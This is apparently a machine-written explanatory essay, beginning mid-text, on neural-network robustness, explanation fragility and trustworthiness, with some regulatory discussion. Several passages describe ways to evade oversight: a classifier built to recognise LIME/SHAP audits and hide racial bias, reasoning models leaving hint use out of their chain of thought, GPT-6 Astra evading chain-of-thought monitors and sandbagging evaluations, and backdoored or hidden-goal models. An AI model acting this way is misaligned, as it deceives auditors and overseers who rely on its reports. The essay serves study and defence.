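
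In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer.

Some of these maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no training or classifier. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the maps to look for shortcuts. In a photograph of a cow on a pasture, the cow has the sharpest edges, so such a map would outline the cow even if the classifier relies on the grass, and the user would be falsely reassured.

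The test's results can depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation picked out the right object and passed. It may have failed on ordinary photographs partly because they contain one obvious object, which any method would highlight. Methods that leave the gradients unmodified have done better. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), all the methods of this kind that were tested were sensitive to the weights.

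### The same answer with a different explanation

A map that does depend on the network can still be fragile. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for small changes to an image that would alter its saliency map as much as possible without changing the network's answer. They tested three attribution methods on 512 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. In one case, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above it. The network's confidence hardly changed either, so the output would not have alerted a user.

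Even with random changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But the highlighted area as a whole hardly moved, so a person might not have noticed the difference. Deliberately chosen changes did far more damage. The networks' answers show the same gap between the average and worst cases.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new map in advance. They altered a picture $x$ by gradient descent to minimise

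$$\big\|h(x_{\text{adv}})-h^{t}\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\big\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-g(x)\big\|^2$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ is the map they wanted, $g$ is now the network's output, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search keeps that output constant. A picture of a dog got the map of a cat. Another picture got a map that spelled out a message stating that someone had manipulated the explanation. The method worked on all six kinds of map and four network designs they tried.

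Both papers trace this to curvature. If an input changes by a small amount $\delta$, the gradient changes by roughly

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x)\approx H\delta$$

where the matrix $H$ measures how fast the gradient itself changes. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the cow classifier's gradients are 3 and 1 for every photograph and nobody can shift them. A deep network bends sharply in many places, and with thousands of inputs, an attacker can choose the signs of the changes so that their effects on the gradient add up.

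The simplest example of a bend is a network that returns the larger of two inputs, $S=\max(x_1,x_2)$. At (0.51, 0.50) the score is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the explanation gives all the credit to $x_1$. At (0.50, 0.51) the score is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the credit goes to $x_2$. The gradient switches because it is perpendicular to the line of inputs that share a score, and that line has a corner where $x_1=x_2$. Both explanations correctly describe the effect of a tiny change, but they don't show that either input alone would have given nearly the same score.

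Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the change in the normalised gradient is at most the largest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along this surface of equal output. They propose calculating the explanation from a smoothed copy of the network, with its corners rounded off. With the amount of smoothing they recommend, the gradient in the example is about (0.50, 0.50) at both points. Smoothed maps were substantially harder to manipulate, though an attacker who knows about the smoothing can still target it. The smoothed map also describes a slightly different network from the one that produces the answers.

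Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the fragility of these explanations lies in the network, not the explanation method, because each map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at its own input. A doctor who uses a map to decide where to take a biopsy could still be misled.

Choices a developer makes in good faith can also change an explanation. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compared classifiers built on different ways of measuring distance between data points. The classifiers could perform similarly but give explanations that were not interchangeable.

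### A classifier that recognises the audit

These attacks alter the input, but Slack and colleagues asked what a dishonest developer could do by altering the model. They imagined a company that wants to sell a biased classifier to a customer or get it past a regulator. The customer or regulator can query the model and will examine it with LIME or SHAP.

Both methods test altered copies of an input, and those copies often look unlike any real case. A company can exploit this with three components:

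1. A biased classifier $f$, which uses only a sensitive attribute such as race.
2. A harmless classifier $\psi$, which uses an irrelevant feature.
3. A detector, trained on real records and altered copies, that guesses which kind an input is.

The combined system gives $f$'s answer when the input looks real and $\psi$'s answer when it looks altered. Slack and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, which contains records on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. In one example, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 for the biased classifier alone. For the combined system, it gave race a weight of zero and the irrelevant feature a weight of 0.42.

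| Data | Irrelevant feature replaced the sensitive one at the top, LIME | The same, SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 100% of cases | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (race) | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (gender) | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool, particularly when $\psi$ used two irrelevant features. The system built to fool LIME agreed with the original biased classifier on all real cases, while the one built to fool SHAP agreed on only 75% to 91% and so lost some of the original's bias.

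The two methods also failed in different ways as the detector improved. Race kept appearing in LIME's explanations until the detector was fairly accurate, after which LIME was very vulnerable. SHAP began to decline earlier, but more gradually. Explanations, like the networks themselves, can therefore be brittle or degrade gracefully.

The attack is limited because it hides the bias only from tests that use artificial inputs. On real COMPAS records, the system classifies every African American defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk, so a table of its decisions by race would expose the bias. Subtler bias would be harder to find this way, since unbiased classifiers can also produce different rates of high-risk classifications for different groups.

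Gradient maps have a similar weakness. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function can have any slopes in directions away from the data while keeping the same values on the data. A developer could therefore train a network to give the same answers but produce a different map. Researchers are still working on defences, including *SHLIME* (2025), which aims to counter the attack by Slack and colleagues.

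### Robust networks and readable gradients

If fragile networks have fragile explanations, making the network more robust might improve both. Adversarial training gives some reason to expect this. When each input may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

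Training against the worst case therefore penalises every pixel to which the loss is sensitive. A pixel keeps a large gradient only if using it reduces the loss by more than the penalty, so the faint, scattered patterns that clutter an ordinary saliency map should shrink.

Two 2017 papers cited by Ghorbani and colleagues found that networks that resist attacks are also easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues later showed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people recognise, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise.

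This evidence rests largely on how the maps look, and the edge detector shows that looks can mislead. A readable gradient may also reveal that the network has a bad reason for its answer. Adversarial training against changes of a few brightness steps doesn't stop a network from using a field of grass, because such small changes can't remove the field. The clearer map might help a developer notice the shortcut, but the training would not have fixed it. A network that resists attacks on its answer may remain vulnerable to attacks on its explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction of input change that most harms the answer can be perpendicular to the one that most harms the explanation.

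### Whether written reasoning reflects the cause of an answer

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The answer is not guaranteed to follow from these steps, even though they read like a rule trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful if the relevant information passes from the prompt through the written steps to the answer, and unfaithful if it goes straight from the prompt to the answer, leaving the steps as a rationalisation.

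Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without the hint, say with C. It then gets the same question with a remark that a professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint almost certainly caused the change, so faithful reasoning should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

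Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and in 3,115 of these cases the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint's role. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and had little to do with their size. Models acknowledged information from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a false claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

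These percentages vary widely across studies and scoring methods. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young attributes the gap from Chen and colleagues' result to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The scoring method also affects the result. One automated judge rated 69.7% of all Young's cases as faithful, while a different procedure rated 82.6% of the same cases that way. The safest conclusion is that reasoning models often leave out something that changed their answer, and that no single rate describes how often.

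The final answers users see may be even less informative. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but final answers are also much shorter and would be expected to omit most of the reasoning.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers on standard benchmarks. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then answer "yes" again when the question is reversed, giving a different argument each time. Models trained to reason did better but were still not entirely faithful.

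Other researchers edit the stated reasoning. If editing a step changes the answer, that step seems to have mattered. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju, 2026) compared this test with a stricter one, in which changing the model's internal activity should produce a predicted new answer. The editing test gave a faithfulness rate of 88.2%, which was 11.4 percentage points too high by the stricter measure. In a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the rate on the stricter test fell from 68% for problems with two steps to 30% for problems with six.

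In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that finding the same concepts in the text and inside the model does not show that they drive the answer. To test whether they do, the researchers had to remove the shared concepts and measure how far the answer's probability fell.

Task difficulty also seems to matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but that a model that has already reached an answer may keep writing reasoning that has no effect on it. If so, written reasoning is most useful for hard tasks and least useful for explaining quick, confident mistakes.

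### Reasoning as a warning of harmful actions

A safety monitor needs only enough evidence to catch a harmful action, not a complete account of the model's reasoning. Researchers call reasoning text that provides this evidence *monitorable*, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness. If a harmful action takes so much reasoning that the model has to write it down, a monitor may catch the action even if other parts of the text are misleading.

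This safeguard weakened in one of the most capable current models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks.

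OpenAI notes that its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But better behaviour is harder to confirm when the evidence of bad behaviour is less visible. In a note added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the release, OpenAI acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

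Design changes could make models even harder to monitor. Astra uses a looped transformer, which can pass a signal through the same layers repeatedly and so do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies may extend the technique until a model's reasoning is unreadable. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

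### Looking inside for planted behaviour

One alternative is to search the network directly for backdoors. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, does this for image classifiers. For each class, it uses gradients to find the smallest patch that makes the network assign almost any image to that class. If the patch has to cover a third of the picture to make the network label other animals "cat", but a small square is enough for "dog", the network probably has a backdoor for "dog". The search requires access to the network's weights, and it works best for small, fixed triggers. A trigger phrase in a language model's prompt is harder to find this way, because words can't be changed gradually as pixels can.

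For language models, researchers have tried to detect the planted behaviour instead of the trigger. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on backdoored models built by Hubinger and colleagues. They recorded a model's internal activity as it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a direction $v$. Their *probe* gives a new prompt with internal activity $a$ the score $v\cdot a$. A randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

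This result is impressive for such a simple method, and the researchers did not need examples of the trigger to build the probe. But the probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand. False alarms could also be a problem. If one request in a million contains a trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each request that contains a trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues also warned that deliberately planted harmful behaviour may be easier to detect than harmful behaviour that develops in ordinary training.

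A 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, came closer to a real audit. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated graders used in training, even where the scoring was flawed. Four teams who did not know the goal then tried to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, failed.

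Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often such audits work. The successful teams could also search the training data, which gave them an advantage besides being able to look inside the model. Still, the difference in access matters because most customers and many outside evaluators of commercial models have the same limited access as the fourth team.

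## What trustworthiness requires

Neural networks that do well in ordinary tests can fail when someone chooses the input, plants training data or flips a single bit, and explanations often miss the problem. Some critics conclude that nobody should trust such systems. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A trustworthy AI system must be robust.
2. Neural networks are not robust in the worst case.
3. Therefore, neural networks are not trustworthy.

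The conclusion follows only if "robust" means the same thing in both premises. There is good evidence that today's networks fail in the worst case. But people who want a trustworthy system to be robust may only mean that it should keep working under the conditions it will meet, and a network can do that even if some rare disturbance would make it fail. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a trustworthy system must withstand even the most harmful disturbance, and most of the disagreement is about this premise.

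*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes trustworthiness as the ability to keep predefined commitments that ensure a system works correctly, and adds that it depends on the context. On this view, nobody can call a classifier trustworthy until someone has specified what it must do and where. In a hypothetical example, staff at a clinic photograph a patient's mole, and a network labels the picture "benign" or "suspicious". If the label is "suspicious", the patient sees a dermatologist. Otherwise, the patient goes home.

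### Robust in what respect

Freiesleben and Grote proposed a general definition of robustness in 2023, which Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, also uses. It has a *target*, which should stay stable, and a *modifier*, which changes. A full claim also states how far the modifier may change and how much the target may change in response. In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

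$$d\big(T,\;T_{M=m}\big)\le\alpha \quad\text{for every } m\in D$$

Here $T_{M=m}$ is the target after someone sets the modifier to $m$, $D$ is the permitted range of changes, $d$ measures the difference, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance. The mole classifier could face any of these requirements:

| Target | Modifier | Range of change | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all patients | Camera | The ten cameras that clinics use | 2 percentage points |
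| Accuracy over all patients | Pixel values | The worst change to each photograph of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel | 2 percentage points |
| Label of each photograph | Pixel values | Every change of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel | None |
| Saliency map of each photograph | Pixel values | Every change that leaves the label the same | A small shift |

An ordinary network might well meet the camera requirement, but it would almost certainly fail the other three. Calling it "robust" or "not robust" is therefore informative only if we say which requirement we mean.

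The two sides disagree about which changes belong in the range. The words "in the worst case" do not settle this either, because the definition already covers every change in the range. The camera requirement, for example, is a worst-case requirement, since accuracy must hold up even on the worst of the ten cameras.

### A chain of small steps

Hornischer proves that almost no classifier can meet the demand that its labels never change after a small disturbance. He calls a behaviour, such as labelling a picture "benign", robust if a system that shows it on one realistic input also shows it on all realistic inputs within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$. He assumes that trustworthy behaviour must be robust and that the realistic inputs form a *connected* space, which means that one can change any of them gradually into any other without passing through an unrealistic one. It follows that only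 trivial behaviour, which the system shows on every realistic input or on none, can be trustworthy.

To prove this, suppose we score a mole's appearance from 0 for a typical harmless mole to 1 for a typical melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1.

1. The classifier labels the photograph at 0 "benign".
2. If this behaviour is robust, every photograph less than 0.1 away gets the same label, including the one at 0.05.
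3. The photograph at 0.05 is now "benign" too, so the same reasoning applies to it, and the photograph at 0.10 must also be "benign".
4. After 20 such steps, the photograph at 1 is "benign", although it shows a typical melanoma.

To avoid this result, the label must change somewhere along the chain. But then the last photograph before the change has a close neighbour with a different label, so its label was not robust. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the chain longer, just over a thousand steps at 0.001, but doesn't change where it ends.

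The proof is not specific to neural networks. A rule-based program that calls moles wider than six millimetres suspicious must also change its answer somewhere, and so must a doctor who has to choose between two words. Even a classifier that never made a mistake would fail the requirement if the right answer changes at some point between 0 and 1. The theorem is therefore evidence against the requirement, and no evidence that neural networks are less trustworthy than symbolic programs or people.

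The theorem also does not explain adversarial examples. It concerns borderline cases, where a change of label may be reasonable. Attacks on image classifiers change the labels of clear cases too, such as the photograph at 0, and no theorem of this kind shows that those changes are unavoidable.

The assumption of a connected space can also fail. Yang and colleagues found that training images from different classes in CIFAR-10 lie much further apart than the usual attack can move them. If that held for all realistic images, no chain of such small steps could lead from a cat to a dog, and a classifier could be perfectly robust without giving every image the same label. Hornischer accepts this, but sees a problem for tasks where the classes can't be separated so cleanly. Classifying moles is probably one of these tasks, because some moles really do look intermediate.

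### Four principles that cannot all hold

Hornischer's main theorem does not assume a connected space, or even a distance. It starts from four principles that seem reasonable whatever "robust" and "trustworthy" turn out to mean:

- *Factivity*: if a system robustly shows a behaviour, it shows that behaviour.
- *Robustness*: if a behaviour is trustworthy, the system shows it robustly whenever it shows it at all.
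- *Countermodels*: if a behaviour is trustworthy and the system does not always show it, there is some input on which the system robustly does not show it.
- *Moore-closure*: if a behaviour is trustworthy, it is also trustworthy that no small change can trick the system into that behaviour when it does not already show it.

The last principle is named after the philosopher G. E. Moore's puzzling sentences of the form "it is raining, but I don't know it". Together, the four principles imply that if a system shows a trustworthy behaviour on one of several similar inputs, it shows it on all of them, so no boundary separates inputs where it shows the behaviour from inputs where it doesn't.

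To see why, suppose that "benign" is a trustworthy label but has a boundary. Then some photograph gets the label "suspicious" although a similar one gets "benign", so a small change can trick the classifier. By Moore-closure, it is trustworthy that this cannot happen. Since it does happen here, Countermodels requires some photograph on which it happens *robustly*. The classifier would robustly withhold "benign" from that photograph, so no similar photograph would get the label. But a small change could also trick the classifier there, so some similar photograph would get it. This is a contradiction, so a trustworthy "benign" label has no boundary.

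The reasoning adapts Fitch's paradox, which shows that if every truth *can* be known, every truth already *is* known. Logicians have debated the paradox since 1963. In the adapted argument, the combination of Moore-closure and Countermodels looks most open to doubt. It seems fair to want a classifier that cannot be tricked, but it is less obvious why there should be an input on which it can be tricked robustly. Whether one can reject the demand for such an input depends on how one defines robustness, and Hornischer compares three definitions.

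*Uniform* robustness uses the same distance $\varepsilon$ for every input, as in the chain of moles. It satisfies all four principles and therefore leads to triviality. Hornischer concludes that it is too strong for all but the simplest tasks.

*Non-uniform* robustness requires only that each input has *some* safe distance, however small. Suppose the classifier says "benign" for every value below 0.5. A mole at 0.4 then has a safe distance of 0.1, and a mole at 0.4999 has one of 0.0001. Both labels count as robust, and the behaviour is not trivial. Countermodels fails, because an arbitrarily small change can switch the label to "benign" only for a mole at exactly 0.5, and any range around 0.5, however narrow, contains other moles for which it can't.

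This definition is far too easy to satisfy, as Hornischer himself argues. A typical network's scores change continuously with the input, so if the network answers "stop sign" whenever its score for that answer is above 0.9, every such answer has some safe distance. The network then counts as robust however badly its developers trained it, even if the safe distance is smaller than the smallest difference a computer can store.

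*Probabilistic* robustness requires that a system show the behaviour on most similar inputs, with a probability above some threshold $\tau$. This definition does not satisfy Countermodels or full Factivity. Factivity can fail because a photograph could get the label "suspicious" while 80% of similar ones get "benign". To show how Countermodels fails, Hornischer uses a system that has two states, $a$ and $b$, and shows a behaviour only in $a$. The states similar to $a$ are $a$ itself, with probability 3/4, and $b$, with probability 1/4. The states similar to $b$ are $a$ and $b$, with probability 1/2 each. With $\tau$ at 2/3, the behaviour is robustly present in $a$, but neither robustly present nor robustly absent in $b$. This violates Countermodels because the behaviour is not trivial, yet it is robustly absent in no state.

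Hornischer considers this a promising middle way but leaves open whether it is satisfactory. It is close to what Robey and colleagues measured when they counted the images a network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random disturbances. The difficulty at a boundary remains, because a mole at 0.499 would get "benign" on only about half of the similar photographs, and its label would fail if the required share were much above one half. The requirement also doesn't account for someone who deliberately searches for the similar photographs that get a different label.

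A more practical option for a designer is to relax the tolerance. Suppose the classifier answers "unsure" for every mole that scores between 0.45 and 0.55. A tiny change can still turn "benign" into "unsure", so the labels are not robust in Hornischer's uniform sense. But no change in score smaller than 0.1 can switch the label between "benign" and "suspicious". The clinic has to handle more referrals, and the scheme works only if the network scores clear cases correctly, which an adversarial input prevents.

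Hornischer also sketches how the theorem might apply to explanations, replacing "robustly shows a behaviour" with "shows a behaviour, and we can explain why". Factivity then requires an explanation to be true to what the system did. Moore-closure follows if anyone who can explain a behaviour can also explain why they can explain it. Since explanations are not trivial, Countermodels has to fail. So there must be some behaviour that we can explain whenever the system shows it, although we can never explain why the system does *not* show it.

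This result is weaker than the robustness theorem because it treats an explanation as something one either has or lacks, while most real explanations are partial. Saliency maps and written reasoning also often fail Factivity, so in practice they have problems well before the theorem applies.

### Who would attack, and how

If the strictest requirement is impossible to meet, defenders of the original argument can adopt a narrower one: where attackers exist, a system is untrustworthy if an attacker can make it fail on *clear* cases. This is the motive for Hornischer's robustness principle. He thinks that one cannot trust a classification that is open to attack, even if it is correct and the network learned it from good data.

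The argument for this position is strong when the system is a spam filter or an agent that can spend money. An attacker controls the input to such a system, profits from its errors and can easily try again, so the rarity of harmful inputs offers little reassurance. The position is much less relevant to a system that no attacker can reach, and it does not establish what an attacker would do.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most work on defences had got this last point wrong. Researchers usually assumed that an attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker may submit and looked for a real case of each kind:

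| Limit on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody must be able to see the change | No convincing case found |
| The content must stay the same | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | Disguising a banned person's face from a camera while guards watch |
| The input must carry a certain message | Sending spam |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

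Viewers don't mind if a pirate crops the boxing match or films it from a television screen, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes. A defence against invisible changes is of little use against such an attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Nobody had broken the classifier within that limit. When Gilmer's team altered only the background and left the digit readable, its accuracy fell to zero. They also tried a cruder attack that required no knowledge of the network, drawing a line across the picture at a random angle. Half the time, this caused an error within six tries.

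The simplest attack is to submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the system gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this "test set attack" works against every classifier that makes errors, and that a defence that lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs makes the attack more effective.

One member of the team, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees about how much ordinary accuracy should count. In a separate passage of the same paper, he argues that the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. Gradient attacks produce errors of this kind. He thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that there is never an attacker and too pessimistic to assume that there always is.

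This suggests a calculation. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. An ordinary network has accuracy $a_0$ on normal inputs and $r_0$ under attack, and a defended one has $a_1$ and $r_1$. If all errors are equally costly, the defended network is the better choice when

$$q > \frac{a_0-a_1}{(a_0-a_1)+(r_1-r_0)}$$

The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the section on defences classified 99.5% of clean images correctly. The best defended model classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones. If the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the defended model makes fewer errors overall when more than 5.82/(5.82 + 73.71), or about 7.3%, of inputs are attacks. In a similar comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the threshold was 7.1%. For most uses, that would be a very high rate of attack. But an error that an attacker chooses may do far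 more harm than an ordinary one, and if it does 20 times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.4%.

Both sides are partly right about the mole classifier. It may have attackers, because a clinic that earns money from removing moles gains whenever a harmless mole is labelled "suspicious". But the clinic chooses the photographs, so it can submit a picture of another patient's melanoma instead of altering pixels. Adversarial training, which the section's original argument would have led developers to work on, would not help against that. Checking where each photograph came from would help, as would auditing clinics with unusually many referrals.

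### Relying on a good record

Another reply to the argument is that people often rightly rely on things they cannot explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and were justified because they had evidence that it did. He argued that carefully tested accuracy should often matter more than explanation in medical AI too. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek had similarly argued that a good record, expert judgement and proper testing can justify belief in the result of a computer simulation, even if nobody can follow every step of the computation.

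How much trust a record can justify depends on its size. Suppose the classifier has seen $n$ melanomas and missed none. If its true miss rate were $p$, the probability of missing none would be $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once $p$ is greater than about $3/n$, so 300 melanomas without a miss support, with 95% confidence, a miss rate of at most 1%. If 2% of patients have a melanoma, the clinic needs to see about 15,000 patients to collect that many cases.

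The record also has to contain the errors. If the classifier labels a melanoma "benign", the patient goes home without further tests, and the cancer may be discovered years later at a different hospital, or never. The classifier will look more accurate than it is unless somebody follows up a sample of the patients it cleared.

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that future patients resemble past ones. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models with impressive accuracy in training often fail in unexpected ways in real use. For example, if doctors in the training hospitals tended to lay a ruler next to moles that worried them, the network might learn to look for the ruler. It would then have an excellent record in those hospitals but perform poorly in a clinic where doctors don't use rulers.

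Knowledge requires more than a correct answer. In Bertrand Russell's example, someone who glances at a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours ago gets the right time but doesn't know it, since a glance one minute earlier would have given a wrong answer. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that robustness matters to trust and that reliability alone is not enough. Hornischer compares robustness in detail to the requirement that a person who knows something would not have been wrong in similar circumstances.

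The comparison shows what a track record lacks, but not that an explanation has to supply it. A trial in clinics without rulers would reveal the shortcut, and a saliency map might too, though it is less dependable. London's position therefore holds in a limited form. A track record justifies reliance without explanation if it comes from the conditions of use, if it captures errors, and if someone notices when those conditions change. Such a record does not justify reliance when there is an attacker, who can create conditions that are not in it.

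### Dependable systems with undependable models

The premises of the original argument also conflate "system" and "network." Gilmer and colleagues observe that self-driving cars have to cope with stop signs that have blown over or were never put up. Designers must therefore build a car that stays safe when its classifier misses a sign, whatever the reason. If they succeed, an attack on the classifier does no more damage than a sign blowing over.

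How much a safeguard adds depends on whether it fails together with the model. Suppose the mole classifier misses 10% of melanomas, and a doctor who checks every photograph also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, only 1% of melanomas get past both. If the doctor is busy and simply accepts the classifier's label half of the time, the figure is

$$0.10\times(0.5\times1+0.5\times0.10)=5.5\%$$

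In the clinic as described, the doctor sees only patients labeled "suspicious", so this safeguard catches false alarms but not missed melanomas.

The best safeguards don't rely on the model's input. A doctor who examines the mole itself isn't affected by any change in the photograph's pixels, while a second network that reads the same photograph may well fail in the same way as the first. The limits on agents described in the section on defences work similarly, since they apply whatever the model outputs.

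This seems the most effective reply to the argument from vulnerability, but it puts the burden on the developer to show that the safeguards work, including when people are tired and when an attacker knows about them. The reply is also weak when a system offers nothing except the model's answer, such as a chatbot giving medical advice to someone at home.

### What official documents require

Official documents mostly ask for robust *systems* but do not require them to be impossible to fool. The 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Under technical robustness, they call for resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and reliable, reproducible results. They also call for human oversight and transparency. The guidelines are voluntary and set no numerical limits.

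The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, made some of this binding for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. A system has to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and developers can do this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. It must also resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples.

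The words "appropriate" and "as possible" largely determine how much Article 15 requires. A developer must take measures against adversarial examples, but the article does not require those measures to always succeed. One harmful pattern of pixels would therefore probably not be enough to show that a system breaks the law. The technical standards that should make these duties more precise are late.

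That delay was one reason the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that assesses job applicants or borrowers, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

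The mole classifier belongs to the second group if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, as diagnostic software usually does. The AI Act then applies alongside medical device law, though the Omnibus allows the Commission to lift individual duties where the product's own law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has also proposed going further by moving medical devices to a part of the Act whose products mainly follow their own sector's rules (CPME, 2026). The European Union expects those rules to adopt requirements like those of Article 15 eventually, so the move would affect who checks robustness and when, more than whether the check is required.

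The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a new edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2025. The taxonomy provides a common vocabulary rather than a test that a system can pass. For classifiers, it distinguishes evasion (adversarial inputs), poisoning, and attacks on privacy, and it describes each attack by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. It also covers prompt injection and other attacks on generative models. NIST warns that known defences have limits. A developer who specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and access has written down a threat model, which is close to what Gilmer and colleagues wanted.

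For the mole classifier, the three documents would call for different evidence:

| Document | Force | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group's guidelines, 2019 | Voluntary | Accuracy in real clinics, repeatable results, and a plan for moles the network can't judge |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding from 2 August 2028, if medical devices stay in the same part of the Act | Stated accuracy, tests with faults and poor photographs, and measures against poisoning and adversarial examples |
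| NIST's taxonomy, 2025 | Voluntary | A list of who could alter photographs, training data or weights, and an attack test for each |

Suppose a researcher with a copy of the weights finds a pattern of small pixel changes that turns "suspicious" into "benign" on most photographs. The label is not robust under Hornischer's uniform definition, but it would not have been robust anyway. NIST would classify this as an evasion attack by someone with full knowledge of the model, and the next step is to establish whether anyone outside the company could carry it out. Article 15 would require the developer to show how it prevents or detects such changes, for example by having the clinic's camera sign each picture so that the software can reject altered ones. The guidelines would also require a fallback for patients whose photographs the software rejects.

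A signature would stop the pixel attack completely, but it would not help a patient whose melanoma looks unlike any in the training data. For such cases, the developer needs the 15,000 patients and follow-up of those sent home on the model's result.
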